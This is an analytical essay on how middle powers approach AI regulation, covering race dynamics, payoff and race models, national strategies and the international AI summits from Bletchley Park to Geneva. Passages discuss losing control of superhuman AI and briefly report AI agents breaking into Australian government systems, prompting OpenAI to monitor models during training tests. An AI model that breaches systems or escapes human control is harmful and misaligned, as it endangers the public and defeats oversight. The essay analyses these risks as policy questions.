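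The best evidence on investment comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, uses data on venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law took effect. This removes trends that affected all European industries or all data businesses alike. In Europe's data-dependent industries, funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the rest.

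That result is more persuasive than the surveys because it is based on what investors did. But it covers one type of funding round, not total investment. It also concerns a privacy law that applies to almost any company holding personal data, whereas the strictest duties in the AI Act apply to a few very large developers, most of them American.

### The case against deregulating to win

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks a more ambitious version of the argument, in which a state drops its safety rules to win a technological race and promises to restore them afterwards. He thinks this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away. He rejects all three assumptions. In his view, each state that deregulates gives its rivals a reason to follow,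 and all of them end up with more dangerous technology and no lasting advantage.

Abiri gives good evidence that a lead in AI is hard to keep. On Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent ahead in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problems, the gap fell from 24.3 to 1.6 percentage points during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri thinks knowledge spread through published models, researchers changing jobs and cheaper training. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years.

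A country only a few months ahead could still pull away permanently if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly, and figures from 2024 can't rule this out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they think it makes racing more dangerous because the winner might lose control of its AI.

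Abiri's evidence that rules do little to slow companies is weaker. He cites the "regulatory sandbox" of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a scheme in which firms try out new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that passed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. However, firms that pass are probably already better than average, and a sandbox helps firms through existing rules, so its results are weak evidence of the effect of adding new ones. Abiri also cites, as early evidence on AI regulation, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main stimulus to growth, but they were referring to growth in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

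China's experience does not fully support either side. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months during a compulsory security assessment. Abiri uses the episode to show that China regulates AI, although American opponents of regulation often assume that Chinese companies work without constraint. The episode also shows that a safety rule can delay a company's product for months. But Chinese developers closed most of the gap with the Americans during 2024, so the delay did no obvious lasting harm to the country's position.

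On the third assumption, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race between the United States and China. The first two are old dangers, that a country may lose the race or that its rival may start a war to avoid losing. The third is that people lose control of AI systems much more capable than they are. A race makes this more likely because it gives developers less time to solve the problem and leads them to divert staff and money from it. It also increases secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

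*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, borrows a simple description of the time problem. A developer has a capability frontier, the level of AI it has reached, and a safety range, the highest level it knows how to handle safely. The developer is safe as long as its safety range is above its frontier. It can stay safe by raising the range through safety research or by slowing its advance, but a race takes away the second option.

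The best reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rival could give up part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country level with its rival couldn't. The argument is logically sound, but it depends on the leader choosing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in whether people could control the resulting systems.

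The critics disagree about how real the race is. Abiri thinks Beijing is making a version of the same bargain, because it softened its 2023 rules on generative AI before adopting them. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to build superhuman AI, and think American companies and officials have promoted the idea that it is. They worry that China may start racing because the United States insists that China already is.

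### A payoff table for two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, compete for ten points of income from AI, with all numbers invented for illustration. If their rules are equally strict, each gets five points. If only one drops its safeguards, it attracts business from the other and gets eight. Each country that drops its safeguards also causes two points of expected harm at home and two in the other country, because cyberattacks and dangerous models cross borders. The first number in each pair is A's result and the second is B's.

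| Invented payoffs | B keeps its safeguards | B drops its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A drops its safeguards | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A does better by dropping its own, with six points instead of five. If B drops them, A still does better by dropping its own, with one point instead of none. B reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both deregulate and get one point each, when they could have had five each by keeping their safeguards.

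The result depends on how much business a country gains by deregulating alone and how much harm it suffers at home. A gains three points of business and loses two to harm, so it comes out one point ahead. If leads disappear quickly, as Abiri argues, and the business gained is worth only one point, A would get four points by deregulating alone and five by keeping its safeguards. If B dropped its safeguards, A would still do better by keeping its own, with two points instead of one. The dilemma would then disappear, even though the danger from AI would be the same.

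Researchers who build formal models of the race disagree about which numbers are realistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and does not count the harm from unsafe AI. Under these assumptions, a state that pauses alone always loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the chance of winning and the size of the winner's advantage, and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium.

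*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pausing can each be stable, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. If international competition works this way, trust and verification may do more good than in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to deregulate whatever the other does.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

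Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

- *n*, the number of teams;
- *c*, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*;
- *s*, the precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety);
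- *e*, enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

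In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

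*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with enmity and with the number of teams and falls as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
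|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure enmity on this scale. With two teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity removes the risk entirely. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, but extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more and teams know only their own capability.

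Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. This result may not apply to state institutes that publish what AI models can do. Teams in the model learn only who is ahead, whereas the main purpose of testing is to find faults that someone can fix. Later work also points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

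### Countries with no lead to lose

The race argument doesn't fit a middle power well. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team whose capability is more than one point below the leader's cannot win, even if it takes no precautions and the leader takes all of them. A country with no frontier developer is in roughly this position, so Japan, for example, would not overtake the United States even if it abolished all its AI rules.

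A middle power can also influence the race by financing a new frontier developer, which adds a team and usually raises the risk in the model, or by helping the leading countries trust each other, which lowers enmity. Neither depends much on how lightly it regulates companies at home.

The case for light rules in such a country must therefore rest on investment and adoption. A country without a frontier lead can still lose a promising start-up or a data centre, and its citizens lose out if useful products arrive late. These concerns are reasonable, but there is little sign in the figures that AI rules are the main cause of either problem.

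In Britain, a survey by the industry group Tech Nation found that 43 per cent of founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri cites this figure as an example of the argument that regulation drives companies away. But Britain had no general AI law for them to escape, and Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialist talent and of capital for growing companies.

Comparisons between countries don't clearly favour the light-touch group either. Britain attracted more private AI investment than France or Germany in 2025, but France and Germany, which are under the EU AI Act, each attracted more than three times as much as Japan, whose AI law has no penalties. Canada has no AI law, yet its smaller firms use AI much less than French and German ones do. These comparisons show that having few rules is not enough to attract money or customers. They can't prove that regulation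 is harmless, because the countries differ in many other ways and most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri relies on, blames Europe's weakness in technology on small and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour law more than on digital regulation. She accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small firms. A government that wants more AI companies might therefore gain more by reforming its pension funds or its visas than by avoiding an AI law.

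The cost of a rule to the local economy also depends on which firms it covers. Rules for everyone who uses AI in recruitment or lending apply to thousands of local firms, and the evidence on compliance costs is mostly about rules of this kind. Frontier developers are almost all foreign companies, so rules that cover only them cost a middle power's own firms little unless the developers raise their prices or keep products out of the country. The economic case for light regulation is therefore weakest against the rules that would do most for frontier safety.

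The claim that a country without strong AI companies loses its say in safety has little support so far. Britain gained early access to American models through the skill of its testers, and the EU gained legal power over developers through the size of its market. A large domestic industry might have given either more influence, but neither needed one to gain that access or power. But Britain's loss of access in September 2026 suggests that skill alone is a fragile basis for influence.

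### Criticism in Britain and Canada

Critics in Britain objected as soon as the government adopted Clifford's plan. Heywood (2025), in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*, wrote that the official response played down the risks. Sadhu-Singh, in *The unveiling of the UK walk on the AI path*, doubted that "economic euphoria" about AI could justify light-touch regulation. She also thought the government and perhaps the technology companies were more prepared for AI than the public, so plans to use it in public services could fail for lack of consent.

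Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had already said that Britain did not need to follow either the United States or the EU, and that it would "test AI long before we regulate". A year later he wrote in the UK government's progress report that his task was "supporting growth while upholding the highest standards of safety".

Testing AI models before regulating them makes sense, because a government that understands a technology will write better rules for it. But this works only if the government says what findings would lead it to act. British officials had been testing models since 2023 and had found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading one. Starmer left office in July 2026 without a bill on frontier AI, and he had not said what findings would have led to one.

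The Canadian law professor Michael Geist is harder to dismiss as a supporter of regulation for its own sake. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, he calls the decision to drop an EU-style act justifiable, because other countries have not adopted the European framework and the EU has struggled to implement it. He also welcomes the Canadian strategy's support for open-source AI and its decision not to impose new licensing rules on training data.

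Geist complains that the government dropped the cheap and popular rules along with the expensive ones. He has proposed an AI Transparency Act that would require disclosure of where organisations use AI, which works developers used for training, and when governments or the police demand information about users. In its strategy, the government promises to work on transparency over time, mentions watermarks and offers a voluntary certificate. Geist adds that more money for the safety institute cannot solve problems such as automated hiring decisions or police use of AI.

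He also makes an economic case for regulation. Canada can never outspend private investors, he writes, so its main contribution to AI should be a legal framework that gives people confidence to invest in the technology and use it. However, his proposals would do little about the dangers of frontier models. For example, a list of the books in a training set doesn't show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

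Taylor Owen of McGill University, who served on the government's AI task force, said the document was, in its details, an adoption strategy. He told Osman (2026), in *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn*, that the government could describe its computing plans "to the dollar" but not its protections. Canada's largest union, CUPE, feared that algorithms nobody could see or challenge would manage workers.

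The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, replied that good rules take time and praised "pragmatism, not panic". Prime Minister Mark Carney promised a bill on children's online safety within weeks. The need for time is a fair reason to delay rules on frontier models, which change quickly and which Canada can't easily control. But legislators can require companies to disclose where they use AI without predicting how the technology will develop, so it is a poor reason to delay that requirement.

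### Leicht's case for working on deployment

Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion about frontier rules without relying on the claim that they harm growth. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers can't control how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that AI safety campaigners waste effort when they push middle powers to try.

He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool but doubts that the EU would enforce it against American resistance. He also questions how much the European rules add to California's Senate Bill 53, which already requires some transparency from the same companies.

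Leicht thinks the attempt does harm as well. American opponents of AI safety can present it as a European import, and governments elsewhere stop listening to advisers who want them to spend scarce diplomatic influence on a global cause. He would put the effort into deployment, meaning how a country uses AI and copes with its effects. He gives several reasons why this is safety work:

- Criminals may attack rich middle powers first, because their people have money and their governments are poorly prepared.
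- If AI replaces workers and the income goes to American companies, a middle power can't easily tax those companies to support the unemployed.
- Frightened governments may start conflicts or cut off supplies of chipmaking equipment, which would make the development of advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.

Leicht expects some readers to object that a market-access law governs only what companies sell, not what they develop. He replies that this distinction matters little in practice, because no company will build a separate frontier model for each market. He expects others to argue that AI is so dangerous that even a small chance of influencing its development is worth pursuing. He answers that advocates have limited money, talent and credibility, and would reduce more risk by using them on national strategy.

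Abiri's evidence that leads are short-lived supports Leicht here, though Abiri wants stronger rules. If a dangerous ability reaches openly available models within months, a duty on the leading developers only delays the danger. A hospital, for example, then needs better defences with or without the duty. The delay would still be useful, because it gives the hospital time to install them.

Australia's experience with OpenAI partly counters Leicht's argument that middle powers lack the leverage to affect AI development at all. After the Medicare breach, public pressure from Australia led OpenAI to monitor its models in real time during training tests. OpenAI made this change voluntarily, under the threat of embarrassment and without any foreign law, but Australia still had some leverage over development.

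Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could also share safety methods, an option that Leicht's choice between regulation and deployment leaves out. No state wants its rival to lose control of an AI system, so a country that discovers a better safety method has good reason to publish it, and others have good reason to adopt it. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A middle power could contribute safety methods even if it has no control over foreign developers, provided its researchers can work on models advanced enough for the results to be useful.

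Leicht's advice to concentrate on resilience faces a harder problem, because good defence depends on information that developers hold. Australia couldn't repair its Medicare portal until OpenAI reported the weakness. A country that followed his advice would soon want a law requiring foreign developers to report such incidents quickly.

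## Summits as a means of leadership

A government can organise a summit in months and, if enough invitees accept, bring together dozens of other governments and the heads of the leading AI companies. Passing a law takes years, and it works only on companies that want access to the country's market. Britain held the first such summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is preparing a fifth summit for June 2027.

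The series has no treaty behind it, no permanent staff and no fixed membership, so each host can change it almost completely.

### What a host controls

The country that hosts a summit decides whom to invite. Britain invited only 29 governments and a handful of companies, while people from more than 100 countries attended each of the summits in Paris and New Delhi. A small group can usually agree on more, but the countries it leaves out have little reason to respect the result.

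The host also picks the topics. The summits' official names show how the topics changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

Less visibly, the host's officials draft the declaration and finish most of it before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a copy of India's draft dated 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. It differs from the final version only in small corrections of spelling and grammar, so the leaders changed nothing of substance. Governments had probably bargained over an earlier version, since this one was already a revised draft.

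However, a host can't make anyone sign the summit's declaration. A government that dislikes one passage can refuse the whole text, so a host who wants many signatures has to take out whatever an important guest might reject.

Hosts have the least control over what happens after their summit, because the next host decides what to continue. A promise is more likely to last if the host makes people who keep working between summits responsible for it, or sets a date by which others can check whether it has been kept.

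### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world's response to the dangers of frontier models. His most disputed decision was to invite China to the summit. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Sunak answered a week before the summit, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to involve all the leading AI powers.

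China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the declaration. In his closing remarks (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), Sunak said that those who wanted China excluded and those who thought it would never agree had both been proved wrong. He was right about the signature, though signing required little of China. Sunak also kept China out of the more practical part of the summit on the second day, when a smaller group of like-minded governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

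In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU accepted that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intends it. They agreed to identify the risks they share and to write their own policies in response, but the declaration imposed no duty on any government or company. It opens with the good that AI could do and welcomes international work on inclusive growth, sustainable development and human rights.

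The most lasting result of the Bletchley Park summit is a review of the science. A UK ministerial statement announced a "State of the Science" report, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. This became the International AI Safety Report, which works somewhat like the reports of the UN's climate panel. Experts from many countries summarise the evidence without recommending policies, so that governments don't have to start every negotiation by arguing about the facts.

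Bengio and his colleagues, 96 experts in all, published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, technical failures and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a few suppliers. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may choose measures that prove useless, while those that wait may be too late to act.

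An update followed in October 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The United States withheld its support from the second edition, which weakened the report politically. But the experts could publish it without American approval, an advantage over a declaration that needs signatures.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain. It kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion, which suited a country with a large technology industry. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, promising to make their approaches to governing AI compatible, and agreed to link their safety institutes. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, but China signed neither the declaration nor the statement.

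The Seoul summit's main achievement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the time of the Paris summit, and to state in it the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

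By December 2025 the research group METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework, all among the twenty signatories. By that count, 60 per cent of the signatories had kept the first promise. The twelve include all the leading American developers, but xAI had only a draft ready in time for Paris, so the figure is lower if the deadline is applied strictly.

Nobody knows how many companies would keep the harder promise. Each company sets its own limits, judges for itself whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite its framework beforehand if it expects to exceed one.

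The commitments probably still had some effect. A few developers had written safety frameworks before Seoul, and the summit created an expectation that every serious developer would have one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice calls for its signatories to write one. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for this, but its commitments are the clearest example from the summit series of a voluntary promise that later became law somewhere.

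The governments did worse than the companies. The ministers in Seoul said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk and have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement has no thresholds.

### Paris, February 2025

The summits began with a focus on safety, but President Emmanuel Macron used the third to attract investment. He told investors that France had the nuclear power their data centres would need, and said Europe was "back in the race" but had to simplify its rules.

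Investment was the summit's most visible result. Macron announced €109 billion for France, including a promised €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield. These two foreign investors accounted for about half of the total or more. The European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four very large computing sites.

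France also raised money for purposes that investors tend to neglect. With support from countries including Germany, India and Kenya, it launched Current AI, a foundation with a $400 million endowment for public datasets and open-source tools. Discord, OpenAI and Roblox backed another new group, which develops free tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. This is safety work, but very different from addressing the catastrophic risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park.

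JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also warned against working with "authoritarian regimes", which most listeners took to mean China. Zhang Guoqing, China's vice-premier, had come to the summit to offer cooperation.

Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It covers access for poorer countries, competition, jobs and the environment, and mentions safety as one of several qualities AI should have. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

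The British government said the statement didn't go far enough in defining how the world should govern AI or in dealing with national security. The American government gave no comparable explanation, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons. Judging by that speech, the United States, unlike Britain, wanted less governance in the text.

Britain's explanation looks weaker because a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance and national security. The United States signed that one too. Britain may have cared more about staying close to Washington than about the wording, though no British minister has said so.

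Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The first edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks earlier to inform the summit, but it had little visible influence on the summit's statement.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first developing country to host the summit, and it wanted to discuss who gets to use AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had already asked governments to "democratise technology" when he co-chaired the Paris summit. More than 20 heads of state or government came to New Delhi, and over 300 exhibitors showed their products next door.

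The New Delhi Declaration has more signatories than any other text in the series. Reports give different totals because countries kept joining. It had 88 signatories, counting countries and organisations, when the summit ended on 21 February, and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural development fund.

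The signatories include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and the United States. Governments with so little in common could all sign because signing imposes no obligations on them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. The signatories often only "take note of" a new platform or set of principles, which in diplomatic language does not imply approval.

The declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety", and it does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The closest it comes is a two-paragraph section on "secure and trusted AI", in which the governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that allow innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice that any country can adapt. The collection could help a country with few experts of its own,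 if someone keeps it up to date.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the declaration came out late on Saturday, though most people had expected it on Friday. It hardly differs from the draft of 10 February, so the extra day presumably went into collecting signatures.

In New Delhi, the companies promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can track the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

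Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind about their own users in 2025, so the first promise required little new from them. The second could matter more for safety because safeguards can easily fail in languages other than English. But the companies set no passing standard, so it will be hard to tell whether any of them has kept the promise.

Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

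Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected central oversight of AI and advised other countries to build their own systems on American technology. India joined Pax Silica the same week.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. The second restores the word "safe", which India left out. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of preparing the content, and public consultations will come first.

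The main event should cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Britain's AI Security Institute spends in a year. The Federal Council says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome, which addresses one of the complaints about the New Delhi summit.

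Switzerland's aims for the 2027 Geneva summit have shifted since planning began. In 2025 the government meant to make human rights one focus of the summit and to present the country as a centre of research and innovation, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). Neither of the two official announcements of August 2026 mentions human rights.

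Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants "stable and effective processes" for international talks on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This may be Switzerland's most useful idea. If he means a small permanent staff that records promises and follows up on them a year later, it would fix the biggest weakness of the summit series. The August plans do not describe such a staff, and it would also need the support of the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

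The Geneva summit will be the first since AI agents broke into government systems in Australia. The Swiss could cite those break-ins to propose a narrow measure, such as an agreed way for a developer in one country to warn a government in another. Few governments could easily oppose this in public.

### Three routes outside the series

Middle powers have also used established organisations to write rules for AI. These already have members, staff and procedures, so a single host has less freedom, but the work is more likely to continue after a meeting ends.

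Japan started the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, naming it after the city where the leaders met that year. By the end of October, the seven governments had agreed on principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The voluntary code calls for developers to look for risks before and after release, report on what their systems can and can't do, and protect them against theft.

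The Hiroshima Process differs from a summit declaration in its follow-up. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme in which companies answer the same set of questions about how they apply the code. About twenty organisations published answers in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and several large Japanese companies. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody audits them. The governments at the Seoul summit also built on the code in their declaration. Because China is not in the G7, Japan achieved this without needing China's agreement, but the code also has no Chinese support.

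The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and separate from the EU, wrote a treaty instead of relying on summits. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it are legally obliged to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The obligation is strongest for public authorities. Each country can decide how to deal with private companies, and national security is exempt, so the convention does little about the dangers of frontier models.

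Countries outside Europe helped to write the convention, but regions were unevenly represented. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations. Five were from Latin America, and most of the others were rich countries such as Japan and the United States. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, too late to change the text. A treaty can bind countries, which no summit has tried to do, but governments absent from the negotiations now have to accept wording that others chose or stay out.

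The United Nations includes every country, but agreement there is slow. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel will summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, so its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Poorer countries may trust a UN body more than a report that began with a British summit, but the report already has two editions and concentrates on safety.

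The UN held its first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Swiss minister Rösti used it to ask for a process that also includes companies, researchers and civic groups, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Because the UN now runs a yearly forum for all countries, the purpose of a separate summit is less clear. A summit's remaining advantages are that company leaders attend and that the host can set a narrower agenda.

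### Whether the series drifted from safety

Critics say that the summits began with a serious purpose and turned into trade promotion. According to Nolan, some people found that New Delhi felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting, and they traced the change to Paris. The texts that governments wrote at the summits support this criticism. At Bletchley Park they wrote about catastrophic harm, and in Seoul about thresholds for severe risk. In Paris they treated safety as one quality among several, and in New Delhi they did not write about it.

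The defence is that a meeting of 90 countries can't have the same agenda as a meeting of 28. Most governments have no frontier developer to worry about, and worry instead that their people will lack affordable access to AI or that it won't work in their languages. Okolo and Raji, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that international AI governance has marginalised these countries' priorities. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan that beyond the photo opportunities in New Delhi he saw a "real hunger" to build open AI that suits local cultures.

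The signatures show how much wider the membership became.

| | Countries that signed the main text | African countries among them | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 28 | 3 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 | 3 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris | 58 | 7 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi | 90 | 12 | Signed | Signed |

Wider membership is a good reason to add subjects, but it doesn't explain why the summits dropped safety. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and India all signed the Bletchley Park warning about catastrophic harm. The ministers' statement in Seoul covered safety, innovation and inclusion together, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed that too. Nothing in these texts suggests that developing countries objected to a paragraph on dangerous models.

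The change of government in the United States and the hosts' own interests each explain why the later summits agreed to less better than the number of guests does, though the two causes are hard to separate. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The Trump administration refused in Paris, then signed in New Delhi, where the text contained nothing that could restrain an American company. France and India, which hosted those two summits, were both looking for investors and wouldn't have wanted to frighten them.

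The wider agenda produced one gain for safety, a promise to test models in neglected languages. The 2023 meeting of 28 governments at Bletchley Park probably would not have produced it.

Schwab and colleagues also summarise two views of what international meetings can achieve. Wilkinson and others, writing in 2026, think meaningful coordination is impossible while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments and institutions cannot enforce anything. They expect this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments have existing institutions to build on. Hodes, writing in the same year, expects voluntary promises to gradually become shared tests, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit support Hodes's view, but they resulted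 from a specific promise with a deadline, and later summits produced few such promises.

### What each host gained

Britain gained the most influence over AI safety. The Blavatnik School of Government's essay *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, written within days of the 2023 Bletchley summit, called it something of a coup for Sunak, since few people would have expected the world to let Britain lead after the turmoil of Brexit. The essay described considerable advantages for the country and no obvious drawbacks. Three years later, that still looks mostly right. Britain launched its safety institute at the summit and started a report that other governments still use, and it now coordinates the network of institutes.

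Those gains came largely from money and staff that Britain provided regardless of the summit. The institute would have been worth having without the summit, although the summit helped make it known and gave companies a public occasion to promise access. The goodwill from Bletchley Park did not stop the White House from telling American companies to hold back their models in September 2026.

The most specific promises that AI companies have made at the summits are named after Seoul. South Korea announced its own safety institute at the Seoul summit and opened it six months later. The country's influence over the companies has not visibly grown since. It had to pass a law to get them to manage the risks of large models, and the law's fines are very small.

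France wanted the Paris summit to attract investment, and companies pledged it. It is unclear how much of this investment resulted from the summit, because companies often hold announcements until they can make them alongside a president. The summit was less successful diplomatically. The United States, which has most of the frontier developers, and the United Kingdom, which founded the summit series, declined to sign its declaration.

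India got both signatures and pledges from its summit. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) calls the declaration a diplomatic victory, and France had failed to get the United States and China to support the same text. But India won their support by removing anything controversial from the declaration beforehand.

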